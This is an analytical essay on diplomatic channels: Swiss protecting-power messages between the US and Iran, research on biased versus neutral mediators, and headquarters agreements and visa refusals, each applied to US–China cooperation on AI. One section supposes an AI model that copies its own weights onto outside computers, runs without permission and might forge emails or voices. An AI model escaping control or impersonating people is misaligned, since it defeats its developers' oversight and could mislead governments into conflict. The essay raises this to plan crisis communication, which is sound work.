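*Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon (2020), is the best account of how the message travelled. The message arrived on an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy in Tehran. A Swiss government network linked the machine to the foreign ministry in Bern and the Swiss embassy in Washington, and only the most senior officials had the key cards. The gist of the message, according to the report, was "Don't escalate". Markus Leitner, the Swiss ambassador, took it by hand to the Iranian foreign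 minister, Javad Zarif, early that Friday morning. Zarif was furious. He called the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, a bully and blamed the United States for all the problems.

The letter's wording is in dispute. A deputy commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on television that the Americans had told Iran to "get revenge in proportion to what we did". *How Trump Pushed U.S. and Iran to the Brink of War*, a New York Times reconstruction by Baker, Bergman and colleagues (2020), reports that American officials denied this, and describes a letter that warned against any retaliation likely to provoke further American action. An Iranian officer might have taken that warning as permission for a small strike. Even if Leitner delivered the letter perfectly, he could not control how Tehran interpreted it.

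Baker and colleagues report that Leitner returned to the foreign ministry by the end of the day to collect a reply. On 4 January Donald Trump tweeted that he had chosen 52 targets in Iran. Zarif replied on Twitter the next day with a remark about barbarians who burn libraries. He also called Leitner that day with another message for Washington, which American officials described as more restrained. The Swiss government confirmed only that a meeting had taken place under its mandate, and told Swissinfo that the contents were confidential.

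Iran began its retaliation at about 5:30 p.m. Washington time on 7 January, firing 16 missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Eleven landed at the al-Asad air base. The missiles killed nobody. Iran then told the Swiss that this was its entire retaliation. The Swiss faxed the message to their embassy in Washington and passed it to Brian Hook, the American special representative on Iran, two minutes after Iran delivered it. Trump and Pompeo saw it within five minutes. The next morning Trump announced that Iran appeared to be standing down and that he would not strike back.

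Baker and colleagues say that the message persuaded Trump to stop. An American official told Hinshaw and colleagues that the Swiss system was "like a light that never turns off", and others said the exchanges had prevented miscalculation. These accounts call for some caution, because they come mostly from unnamed officials who had helped to start the crisis and were glad to have survived it. Even Welti, who once handled such messages as ambassador in Tehran, could "only assume" that encrypted messages had reached the Iranian foreign ministry through the Swiss embassy (*Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran*, 2026).

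Trump also had other reasons to stop. American intelligence had worked out that missiles were coming, which gave commanders time to get their troops into shelter. A defence official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) said that the Pentagon fully expected retaliation, and the CIA's director had predicted an ineffectual missile strike on bases in Iraq. European leaders were urging restraint on both sides. If the missiles had killed fifty Americans, a fax would probably not have been enough to prevent further escalation.

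Still, the Swiss message gave Trump a short, fast statement of Iran's intent. He needed one because satellites could count the missiles in the air but could not show whether Iran meant to fire more in the morning. He could check the statement fairly soon by seeing whether the attacks stopped.

That night an Iranian missile destroyed a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The channel did not prevent this because it carried messages between leaders, which did not reach the frightened crew at the air-defence battery.

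The channel is not always so quick. When Iran attacked Israel with drones and missiles in April 2024, it claimed to have given the United States 72 hours' notice. Washington said it had learned of the attack only through Switzerland, when the strikes were already under way, according to Swissinfo. Either the message was late or one of the governments was not telling the truth. The Swiss would know which, but they declined to comment.

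### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Switzerland has since held the mandate through two wars, and for part of each it had no staff in Tehran to carry it out. It closed its embassy in June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran and shortly before the United States joined in, and reopened it in early July.

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva through Omani officials on 26 February 2026. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, starting the second war. On 2 March the Swiss foreign ministry told Reuters (2026) that its channel had stayed active and worked in both directions. On 11 March it closed its Tehran embassy again, and the ambassador and the five other Swiss staff left Iran by land. The ministry said it would maintain an "open line" between the two governments and that the mandate "can be exercised independently of geographical location", according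 to AFP's *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains 'open line' between US, Iran* (2026).

That is partly true of the messages, since officials in Bern can phone officials in Tehran, and the two foreign ministers had already discussed Iran's dialogue with Washington by phone in 2025. It is much less true of the rest of the mandate. A notice of 27 April on the FDFA's *Representations in Switzerland* (2026) says that the embassy was preparing to resume work gradually but could provide no consular services, so an American in Tehran could not get a passport through it. An ambassador who has left the country also can't deliver a letter to a minister in person, as Leitner did.

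In March the foreign ministers of four other countries, Egypt, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, met in Riyadh to look for a way to end the war. They had trouble finding an Iranian to negotiate with because Israel had just killed the national security chief, Ali Larijani. Egyptian intelligence officers eventually reached the Revolutionary Guards and proposed a five-day halt to the fighting, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Political Wire (2026). Pakistan later brokered the peace talks, though the two sides held a round in Switzerland in June.

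The Swiss disagree about whether the mandate still has a purpose. Some foreign policy experts told Swissinfo that the war had made it obsolete, and critics complain that Switzerland goes easy on Iran to keep the mandate. Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026) reports the defenders' main argument, which is that the line between Washington and Tehran has to stay open. Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute because the ministry reveals almost nothing about how the mandate works in practice. Swissinfo's *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?* reports that the Swiss pass on official messages from Washington, occasionally with an explanation of the context.

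Both camps may be asking too much of a protecting power. The channel was open on 28 February but did not prevent the war, because a protecting power carries only the messages the two governments choose to send. In March, the Egyptians had their own proposal and knew whom to call in the Revolutionary Guards. The Vienna Convention gives a protecting power neither of these mediator's assets.

### If an AI model escaped

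No protecting power has carried a warning about AI, so we have to infer how that would work from cases like the one in Tehran.

Suppose the United States and China have broken off relations, perhaps over Taiwan, and their AI incident channel has closed along with the embassies. Switzerland represents each country in the other's capital. An American developer then discovers that a model has copied its own weights to computers outside the company, including some in China, and is running on them without permission.

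The United States would want to warn China quickly. The Chinese are in the best position to switch off machines in China, and they might otherwise mistake an American AI system breaking into their networks during a confrontation for a cyberattack. The message would go from the White House to the Swiss embassy in Washington, then to the Swiss embassy in Beijing, and then by car to the Chinese foreign ministry.

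The United States could use a page of plain text to tell China when the model got out, which companies or regions seem to be affected and what the model is known to be able to do. It could add that it did not intend this and would not treat it as hostile if China shut the machines down. The statement about intent is the part most like Iran's message of 7 January 2020, and it could matter more than the warning if Chinese commanders were already considering a response.

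The page could also give an engineer's name and phone number. This may be its most useful line, since the two technical teams could then talk directly instead of through the Swiss. But the other side has to be willing to call. Trump once gave the Swiss a telephone number to pass on to the Iranians, and Tehran was still talking through the Swiss when Hinshaw and colleagues published their report in January 2020.

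Speed is the most obvious weakness. The famous five minutes covers only the time from when the Swiss received Iran's message to when Trump saw it. It excludes the time Iran spent deciding what to write, and the message needed no answer. On 3 January, when Washington did want an answer, Leitner spent the day going to and from the foreign ministry. Software can copy itself to a new machine in minutes or less, depending on its size and the connection. A protecting power would be far too slow to help two governments contain an escape, though it might be fast enough to stop them from misunderstanding one.

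Proving that a message is true is harder still. The Swiss can vouch that it came from the American government, but not that it is true, and a government that had launched an AI cyberattack on purpose would send the same denial. Trump could wait and see whether more missiles came, but Chinese officials would have no such simple test, because an accident and an attack might look alike from inside their networks for days. To be believed, Washington would probably have to reveal information that an attacker would keep secret, such as a full list of the machines it knew the model had reached.

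Criminals, or conceivably the escaped model, could fake an email or a voice on the telephone, but they would find it much harder to fake a Swiss ambassador whom the ministry has known for years. The ambassador's message is still only as reliable as the machine in the sealed room. *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020) recounts a 2020 report by the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the manufacturer Omnisec had sold weak encryption devices even to Swiss federal agencies. Nobody has shown that the Tehran fax used one of them. But if an intruder could read or alter messages on the network, delivery by a trusted ambassador would make a false message more convincing.

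Chinese engineers would also want to know which flaws the model was exploiting, how to recognise its files and what its network traffic looked like. A diplomat can deliver pages of technical detail but can't answer questions about it, so each follow-up would have to go back through Bern. Much of the detail would also be secret. The United States might be reluctant to describe its best model's methods of attack to China, and it would have to assume that the Swiss could read whatever they carried. It could encrypt the technical part so that only Beijing could read it, but the two governments would need to have exchanged keys beforehand.

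Most of this preparation would have to happen before the rivals break relations. Switzerland needed about six weeks to take up the American mandate in Iran and eleven to finish the paperwork for Mexico and Ecuador, which would be too slow if a model escaped. Two governments that took the risk seriously could agree now on a standard form for warnings, exchange encryption keys and leave a list of technical contacts with a likely protecting power. This would cost very little. The list should include someone with the authority to switch off a data centre, who probably works outside the foreign ministry, and it would need frequent updating.

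## Do mediators need to be neutral?

A mediator, unlike a protecting power, proposes terms and tells each side what the other will probably accept. Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State who tried to settle the Falklands crisis in 1982, wrote that an honest broker must above all be neutral. Political scientists have disputed this for about fifty years. Whether a mediator must be neutral seems to depend on what the mediator needs the two sides to believe.

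### The trouble with wanting only peace

The best-known argument against neutral mediators comes from Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003). Mediators commonly urge one side to make a concession by warning that the other will otherwise fight, and the argument concerns whether the first side should believe this warning.

Here is a simple version, using Kydd's values multiplied by 100. Countries A and B are dividing something worth 100 points, of which A holds 60 and B holds 40. If they fight, A can expect 40 on average, minus 30 for the cost of the war. B can expect 60, minus its own costs, which only B knows and which could be anything from 0 to 40. If B's costs are below 20, it would rather fight than keep its present share, and A thinks there is an even chance of that.

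A makes one offer. Without more information, its best choice is to keep 45 and give B 55. This leaves a 12.5% risk of war, because B would still fight if its costs were very low.

Now a mediator arrives with its own information about whether B would fight over the present division, and this information is right 60% of the time. If A believes the mediator, its offer depends on what it hears:

- told that B is probably bluffing, A keeps 50;
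- told that B will probably fight, A keeps about 42.

Suppose the mediator has learned that B is probably bluffing. If it says so, A makes the smaller offer, and the mediator can expect a 20% risk of war. If it lies and says B will fight, A offers more and the risk falls to about 3%. A mediator that cares only about avoiding war will lie. It will give the same warning when B really is dangerous, so A learns nothing from the warning and goes back to offering 55.

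A mediator that also wants one side, A, to do well has a reason to be honest with A, because a needless concession by A hurts the mediator too. If a war would harm the mediator as much as it harms A, the mediator will tell the truth as long as it cares about A's share at least 78% as much as A does, and no more than about 138% as much. Above that range, it will hide real dangers so that A won't concede.

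In this example, an honest mediator does not change the overall risk of war, although Kydd presents mediation as making war less likely. The risk falls to 5% when the mediator warns A and rises to 20% when it reports a bluff. These are equally likely, so the average is still 12.5%. A gets slightly more out of the bargain on average. With other numbers, honest mediation can raise or lower the risk of war.

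Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falklands. Galtieri didn't believe it. Kydd thinks this was because Haig sympathised with the British and would have said it whether or not it was true. In 1999 Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. He accepted NATO's terms, which Kydd attributes to Russia's closeness to Serbia. Two cases are limited evidence, and Kydd cites a scholar who thinks Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by 1999.

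The mediator also needs its own sources of information about B. If it only repeats what B has told it, B will bluff to the mediator just as it would to A. Kydd thinks this makes good mediators rare, since a country close enough to B to know its intentions has often come to share its preferences.

### Trusting the other side to keep a deal

Rivals can also fail to agree because each expects the other to cheat. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) modelled this problem and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

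Here each side chooses whether to cooperate. A trustworthy side will cooperate if it expects the other to do the same, while an untrustworthy one would rather take advantage. The mediator knows something about how both have behaved before, and to be useful it must sometimes warn one side not to trust the other. A mediator that only wants a deal will vouch for both sides. One that favours one side will vouch for that side even when it expects it to cheat, because it doesn't mind that side gaining at the other's expense. A mediator's advice is credible when it would prefer no deal to one in which either side exploits the other.

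The published version, Kydd (2006), describes a mediator that cares about the issue, prefers a moderate outcome and does not find conflict too damaging. It adds that reputation can make up for limited bias, because a mediator that expects to be needed again has a reason to stay honest.

Much of the theoretical dispute is about the word "neutral", which can describe a mediator who doesn't care about the terms or one who wants them to fall in the middle. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, used the second definition and found that impartial mediators can be credible even about a side's willingness to fight. But Rauchhaus and Kydd agree that a mediator who wants peace on any terms will have little influence.

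### The statistical studies

Rauchhaus also tested the argument on past disputes, adapting a method that William Dixon had used on 640 disputes between states since the Second World War. The study used a dataset that divides each dispute into phases and rates the bias of third parties on a five-point scale. Impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones, and mediation did better than other kinds of intervention, including coercion.

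In *Who Brings Which Peace?*, Isak Svensson (2009) compared 124 civil war peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Biased mediators produced agreements with power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions for justice more often than neutral ones did. Svensson argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and tend to rush, while biased ones take care to protect their own side.

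Which side the mediator favours also matters. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson 2013) reports that mediators who favoured the government were particularly good at getting settlements in civil wars between 1989 and 2003. Governments fear that rebels will misuse any power they gain, and rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator from the government's camp. Washington and Beijing are both recognised governments with large armies, and neither is in the position of a rebel group, so Rauchhaus's evidence is probably a better guide to them.

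Burcu Savun's 2008 study, summarised in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, finds that the strength of a mediator's ties to one side matters less for the outcome than the difference between its ties to the two sides. This helps explain how countries like Qatar, which hosts a large American base and shares a huge gas field with Iran, can mediate. *Leanings and Dealings* finds a similar pattern for international organisations. In civil wars from 1975 to 2004, organisations whose members supported both sides mediated more successfully than those whose members had stayed out.

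All these studies are limited because nobody assigns mediators to wars at random. Parties that are close to a deal may accept a mediator they would otherwise refuse, or powerful countries may offer to help only where they expect to succeed. The results are therefore better evidence that biased mediators can succeed than that bias causes their success.

### What Norway and Oman wanted

In 1993 Norway brought Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) together for secret talks. Norway's governing Labour Party had old ties to Israel's Labor Party, but the country had also built contacts with the PLO. It could not force either side to do anything. The talks led to mutual recognition and the creation of the Palestinian Authority. Norway gained mainly in standing, including access in Washington that a country of about four million people would not normally have.

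Svensson is unenthusiastic about what Norway achieved, because the talks did not change the underlying conflict. Many now think Sweden's earlier work had a more lasting effect. In the late 1980s, Sweden mediated between the PLO and the United States, Israel's main supporter, and this helped turn the Americans into peacemakers. A neutral mediator can sometimes achieve the most by recruiting a biased mediator with more influence.

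Oman's interests were more practical. It lies across the Strait of Hormuz from Iran and would suffer badly in a war there. It also hoped to buy Iranian gas while keeping its security ties with the United States. American officials met Iranians secretly in Muscat, Oman's capital, in July 2012, and a more senior delegation followed in March 2013. These meetings helped prepare the interim nuclear agreement that Iran reached with six powers that November. Both sides could see why Oman wanted them to agree, so they had little reason to suspect a hidden aim.

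### The US-Iran war of 2026

Oman was carrying messages again when the war began in February 2026. Pakistan and Qatar then led the mediation. A ceasefire paused the fighting in April, and a memorandum of understanding followed in June, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026).

On 21 June, delegations from the United States, Iran, Qatar and Pakistan gathered at Bürgenstock, a resort above Lake Lucerne (RFE/RL's *Delegations Gather For US-Iran Summit Amid Fragile Regional Truce*). Switzerland provided the venue but was not one of the four parties. The next day Qatar and Pakistan, the mediators, announced that the first round was over and that technical talks would follow that week (Swissinfo's *Iran, US to pursue technical talks in Switzerland* (2026)).

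The two mediators had different strengths. The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss talks put Qatar, Pakistan at the center of US-Iran de-escalation* points to Qatar's long experience as a mediator and to Pakistan's location, army and renewed importance in Washington. Pakistan borders Iran and represents Iranian interests in Washington, so it had plenty of contacts. It presumably also wanted a quiet border and Donald Trump's favour.

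The spring and summer agreements did not hold up well. The two sides talked again at the UN General Assembly in September, but by then they were deadlocked over the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran insists that ships take its chosen route and coordinate with its armed forces. The United States has blockaded Iranian ports and escorts tankers through the strait. Both still carry out occasional attacks, according to WGAU's *Vance and Rubio meet with Qatari PM as uncertainty mounts* (2026).

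Qatar's latest proposal takes the problem in stages. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), citing the Associated Press, gives the order:

1. The United States lifts its blockade and releases some frozen Iranian money, and Iran lets international inspectors into the nuclear sites that were bombed.
2. Iran reopens the strait under an arrangement it has made with Oman.
3. The two sides begin negotiations on Iran's nuclear programme.

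The United States objects to Oman's agreement with Iran. This puts Oman in an awkward position as a mediator, because the agreement is now part of the dispute.

At the end of October, an American envoy, Tom Barrack, said the sides were "very close" to an understanding on how to calm things down. *US envoy pushes for 'timeout', credits Qatar, Pakistan* (Hilotin, 2026) also reports that a senior Iranian official had recently called Qatar's latest ideas "unacceptable". After his party lost badly in the November midterm elections, Trump told Vice President JD Vance, who had led the ceasefire negotiations, that the administration didn't need a deal.

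By early December no direct talks were planned. According to *Scoop* (Ravid, 2026), Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before they meet, but the Americans refuse to make concessions in return for a meeting. On 3 December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to hear how they read Iran's position and to check that both were giving Tehran the same message. Qatar talks mostly to Iran's civilian leaders, while the United Arab Emirates is in contact with the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. The next day Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, offered to host talks in Islamabad (Bukhari and Sultan, 2026, *Pakistan PM offers to host Iran, US talks in Islamabad*). Trump has said he won't decide what to do next before the new year.

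This record is reasonable evidence that interested brokers can get talks started. Qatar and Pakistan helped to produce a ceasefire, a memorandum and a summit while the Swiss embassy in Tehran was barely working. But they have not brought the two sides to agreement on Hormuz. One possible reason, based on Kydd's argument, is that Qatar wants the war over so badly that both sides discount its warnings. A simpler explanation is that each side understands the other's terms and dislikes them.

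### Brokers under fire

Qatar has good reason to be anxious. Iran fired missiles at the Al Udeid air base in Qatar on 23 June 2025, after American bombers hit Iranian nuclear sites. On 9 September that year, Israel bombed a building in Doha where leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, were discussing an American ceasefire proposal. The strike killed five members of Hamas and a Qatari security officer. In the 2026 war, Qatar and other American allies in the Gulf were among the first places hit.

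Iran's attacks followed from Qatar's alliance with the United States, and a neutral country without foreign bases would have been less exposed to them. The Israeli strike is more worrying for would-be mediators, because it targeted Hamas negotiators who were in Doha so that others could talk to them, and neutrality would not have removed that risk.

Israel's prime minister apologised to Qatar within weeks of Israel's strike on Doha, and Trump signed an executive order on Qatar's security. Qatar kept mediating, and Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025. But the order did not stop Iran from striking Qatar in 2026. A country considering brokering between much stronger powers should probably expect to absorb some damage before anyone comes to its aid.

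### Who could broker on AI?

The United States and China now discuss AI directly and have little need for a broker. If they stopped talking, the right broker would depend on what was preventing talks.

Suppose China threatens to abandon the AI incident channel unless the United States relaxes its limits on chip exports, and Washington has to decide whether China is bluffing. By Kydd's first argument, Washington should listen to a friend that would also lose if China got the chips by bluffing, so Japan would be more convincing than Switzerland. Pakistan might be similarly convincing in Beijing.

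Suppose both governments have promised not to train models above a certain size, and each suspects the other of still training them in secret. This is Kydd's trust problem, and it is probably the more common one in AI safety, because training runs are fairly easy to hide. The broker must be willing to report cheating by either side, even if that ends the agreement. Many smaller countries would have some reason to report it, since whatever the cheater built would affect them too, but they would also face the anger of the country they accused.

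The UAE and Qatar could find it difficult to mediate between the United States and China because they have a stake in chip controls, one of the main things the two sides are arguing about. The two Gulf states have money, energy and good connections in Washington and Beijing, but they want American chips, which they can buy only with American licences. They also want to do business with China. An Emirati government waiting for a licence is badly placed to announce that an American company has broken the rules. If it told Washington that Beijing would never sign without looser chip controls, American officials would notice that looser controls would also suit the UAE. When Oman mediated between the United States and Iran, it wanted a quiet Strait of Hormuz, which both sides could also want.

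A mediator's dependence on both rivals might still help if it is roughly equal, as Savun's work suggests. But it could also mean that the mediator never tells either rival anything unwelcome.

Knowledge may be the hardest requirement to meet. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that combatants have reasons to mislead mediators, so mediators who know the country and the combatants well are more effective. A mediator on AI would need to judge whether a laboratory's account of its own model is plausible. Singapore has the technical staff to do some of this, and researchers from both countries work with its institutions. But even Singapore can't observe a secret training run, so any mediator that vouched for a training run would need inspectors or reliable measurements from the data centre.

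The broker and the host don't have to be the same country. Qatar and Pakistan brokered the talks at Bürgenstock and Switzerland hosted them, which kept the Swiss out of the argument over terms. An AI institution could divide the roles in the same way. If one rival lost patience with a broker, it could ask for another without moving the secretariat.

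## What does a headquarters agreement guarantee, and can the host still refuse entry?

In a headquarters agreement, a host state gives up some of its ordinary powers over an organisation on its territory. Most of these treaties borrow from a few models. One is the UN's 1947 convention on its specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization. Smaller organisations in particular often copy this convention, according to UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series* (1988). Another model is the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States on its New York headquarters. That agreement has faced some of the hardest tests, mostly over visas.

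### What the host promises

Headquarters agreements usually begin with legal personality, which lets an organisation sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Without it, a testing facility could not own its chips, so a government or company would have to own them and would then have a say in what happened to them.

Section 9 of the New York agreement makes the headquarters district "inviolable", so American officials may enter on duty only if the UN Secretary-General consents. Austria's 1957 agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency has the same rule for the agency's seat in Vienna. The New York district is still American territory, and American law mostly applies there, but the police can't enter to enforce it without permission. The specialised agencies convention separately protects an agency's archives, including all documents it owns or holds, wherever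 they are.

Immunity from the courts stops people from using lawsuits to control the organisation. But if a careless evaluator at an AI facility let a company's model leak, the company probably couldn't sue the facility in the host's courts. Article 28 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) requires the government to ensure that each organisation it signs an agreement with has some way to settle contract and staff disputes. A claim over a leaked frontier model would be much larger than the disputes these arrangements normally handle.

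Staff usually have immunity for their official work and pay no local tax on their salaries, and the most senior officials get full diplomatic immunity.

Sections 11 to 13 of the New York agreement govern entry. American authorities may not impose "any impediments" on delegates, or on others the UN has invited, travelling to or from the headquarters. This applies however bad relations are between Washington and the delegate's government. The United States must grant any visas visitors need "as promptly as possible".

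Section 21 sends unresolved disputes "for final decision to a tribunal of three arbitrators". The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and those two choose the third. If they can't agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses. The procedure has no provision for a Secretary of State who doesn't name an arbitrator.

### Which bodies qualify in Switzerland?

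The Swiss Host State Act lists thirteen kinds of institution that may receive privileges and immunities. An organisation created by a treaty between governments is the simplest case, but the United States and China might never sign one. The act offers several other routes.

| Kind of body | Main conditions | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| International institution | Resembles an intergovernmental organisation, does governmental work, and has international recognition, for example in a policy document adopted by a group of states | A testing centre set up by a joint US-Chinese declaration |
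| Quasi-governmental organisation | Most members are states or public bodies, and it operates in at least two countries | An association of national AI safety institutes |
| Other international body | Works closely with states or international organisations, plays a key role and is widely recognised; allowed only as an exception | A foundation run jointly by governments and AI companies |
| International non-governmental organisation | Charitable or public-interest body under Swiss law | A private safety institute, with no immunities |

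To receive immunities, a body must be non-profit and of special interest to Switzerland, so a commercial venture between an American and a Chinese laboratory would not qualify. A foundation can qualify, as Gavi, the vaccine partnership in Geneva, shows. It is a Swiss foundation with privileges and immunities, and has vaccine makers on its board. A non-governmental organisation can get money and help with hiring foreigners, but a Swiss prosecutor with a warrant could search its offices.

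Under a separate rule, a conference qualifies only if an official body, Switzerland or a group of states convenes it and most participants represent governments or official bodies. The private meetings of AI companies and Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023 would therefore probably not have qualified.

Under the act, the Swiss government may grant privileges and support, including interest-free building loans repayable over 50 years, premises and extra police protection, but nobody is entitled to them. Under Article 31, the government can also revoke privileges or rescind an agreement if it finds abuse. A facility that relied on the act alone would depend on Swiss goodwill, so it would also want a treaty and an outside arbitrator.

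### Yasser Arafat's visa

In November 1988 Yasser Arafat, the leader of the PLO, applied for a visa to address the UN General Assembly in New York, where the PLO had observer status. The United States refused, arguing that when Congress approved the headquarters agreement, it had kept the power to exclude people to protect American security.

The UN had rejected this reading since the 1950s. A legal memorandum in the United Nations' *Status of Headquarters* (1953) warned that if the United States could deny access on security grounds, it could cancel any other right in the agreement on the same grounds. In 1988 the UN's Legal Counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer, made a narrower argument, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988). He said that Congress had kept control over entry to American territory outside the headquarters district,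 its immediate vicinity and the route there, and that Arafat had not asked to go beyond those areas.

Fleischhauer also recalled talks in 1953 between American officials and Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld had accepted that the host could exclude someone if there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the person meant to use the trip as cover for acts against the host's security. The Americans had promised to consult the UN about serious cases. In 1988 they consulted nobody and didn't allege that Arafat would do anything in New York beyond official business.

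On 30 November the Assembly voted 151 to 2 that the refusal broke the agreement, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988). The next day the United States replied that it saw "no basis for changing our decision". The Assembly then voted 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva from 13 to 15 December. Israel and the United States opposed the move, and Britain abstained.

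Arafat did not get into New York, but he spoke in Geneva, and the United States opened a dialogue with the PLO that same week, after he had renounced terrorism. Moving the UN meeting worked because the UN already had a large hall and staff in Geneva, and because Washington had said it would not stand in the way, as The Harvard Crimson's *Arabs Push for U.N. Move to Geneva* (1988) reported.

Arbitration had already failed that year in a related dispute. Congress had passed a law to close the PLO's office at the UN, and the Secretary-General named an arbitrator under section 21, but the United States did not. In its advisory opinion *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988), the International Court of Justice held unanimously that the United States had to arbitrate, but it never did. An American federal judge ruled that June that the law did not apply to the PLO's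 mission, the government did not appeal, and the office stayed open. The UN got the outcome it wanted from a domestic court, but few organisations would want to rely on the host's courts for this.

### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

On 29 August 2025 the United States announced it was denying and revoking the visas of Palestinian officials ahead of the General Assembly. The Palestinian representative, Riyad Mansour, wrote to the UN committee on relations with the host country to ask its chair for help. The United States still did not issue the visas, and the Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, speak by recorded video instead, according to UN News' *UN backs Abbas video address after US visa refusal* (2025).

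The United States refused Abbas entry again in September 2026, and the General Assembly again voted to let him participate in its general debate by video. The new resolution also allows recorded statements at other high-level UN meetings if Palestinian representatives can't attend, according to China Daily's *UN General Assembly allows Abbas to participate in general debate via video* (2026). Palestinian diplomats already accredited in New York could still take part in person.

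Video costs much less than moving the Assembly to Geneva and works fairly well for a speech, but it would be nearly useless to an evaluator who needed to examine a model on computers deliberately cut off from outside networks.

The United States has refused officials of full member states too. In May 2026 it denied visas to a Russian deputy foreign minister and to Iran's foreign minister, who were both due to speak at a Security Council debate that China had convened. PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* (2026) also reports that Washington had threatened to withdraw the visas of Palestinian diplomats in New York unless Mansour dropped his bid to become a vice-president of the Assembly. A host can evidently use visas to pressure people already in the country.

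Despite the war, the United States was ready that September to admit Iran's president but refused visas to some of his delegation, including his communications team, according to Iranian state media cited in Jamaica Observer's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026).

UN members have repeatedly asked for arbitration under section 21. A UN record of a 2020 meeting includes a request from a delegate whose country's diplomats received six-month, single-entry visas and could not travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. In 2014, the United States refused a visa to Iran's chosen ambassador, and Iran eventually sent someone else. Opinio Juris' *The Not Very Persuasive International Law Arguments* (2014) suggested at the time that the United States might refuse to take part in an arbitration.

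### Austria lets the Russians in

In February 2023 the parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 member states, met in Vienna. The meeting coincided with the first anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Austria said it would admit 18 Russian lawmakers, all under European Union sanctions, according to RFE/RL's *Lawmakers Chide Austria For Granting Visas To Russian Deputies For OSCE Meeting*. Eighty-one parliamentarians from 20 countries asked Austria not to, and senior members of the US Congress separately wrote to make a similar request.

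The assembly replied that Austria's headquarters agreement made visas "not a matter of discretion but a matter of legal obligation", according to Vindobona's *Austria Obligated to Grant Visas Says OSCE*. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, agreed and argued for maintaining communication with Moscow. *Ukrainians outraged as Russian lawmakers join Vienna talks* (Birchard and Hudoon, 2023) reports that six Russian lawmakers and three staff came. Ukraine and Lithuania boycotted the talks, which the agreement could not prevent.

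Three weeks earlier, Russia's delegate Konstantin Gavrilov had also accused Austria of withholding visas from permanent and short-term members of the Russian delegation (Gavrilov (2023), in *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*).

Britain and Poland had refused the Russian delegations when they hosted the same assembly in 2022, according to *It's a must* (2023), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Neither country was the organisation's seat. Russia could protest, but the sessions went ahead without it.

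Austria's neutrality may explain part of the difference, since Britain and Poland are in NATO. But Austria also had a headquarters agreement to honour, and Schallenberg said that about 40 international organisations have their seat in Vienna. All of them would have noticed if Austria had started choosing which delegates to admit. The United States also has a headquarters agreement but still refuses entry to some people, probably because it doesn't expect the UN to leave. A host's wish to keep hosting international organisations may therefore protect delegates better than its neutrality or a headquarters agreement does.

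### When the host is willing but its neighbours are not

Austria and Switzerland belong to the Schengen area, a group of European countries that have mostly abolished passport checks between them. An ordinary short-stay visa is valid throughout the area, and any member can enter an alert against a person in a shared database. A host can still admit that person by issuing a visa valid only on its own territory, which Schengen rules allow when international obligations require it. A Chinese evaluator with such a visa for Switzerland would need a direct flight, because changing planes in Frankfurt would mean entering Germany. The evaluator also couldn't live across the border in France, as many people who work in Geneva do.

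EU sanctions can also bar a listed person from entering or crossing any member state. The EU's 2014 decision on sanctions over Ukraine, since extended to the Russian lawmakers, has an exception for a country that must admit someone because it hosts an intergovernmental organisation. The decision also names the OSCE separately, presumably because the OSCE has no founding treaty and its legal status is disputed. An AI institution created by a joint declaration would have the same weakness and would benefit from a similar exception, preferably agreed in advance.

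The last obstacle is travel to the host state. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and Switzerland closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. Switzerland exempted diplomatic flights, but it is landlocked and could not lift its neighbours' bans. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cancelled a trip to UN meetings in Geneva, blaming the flight bans, and spoke by video. Singapore is outside all these European arrangements, which may be an underrated advantage.

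### Are model weights archives?

No court seems to have decided whether an AI model's weights count as an organisation's archives, but there is a reasonable case that they do. As early as 1963, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations included films, tapes and codes among a consulate's archives, and weights are a file on a disk. A clause copied from the specialised agencies convention would also cover documents the facility holds for someone else.

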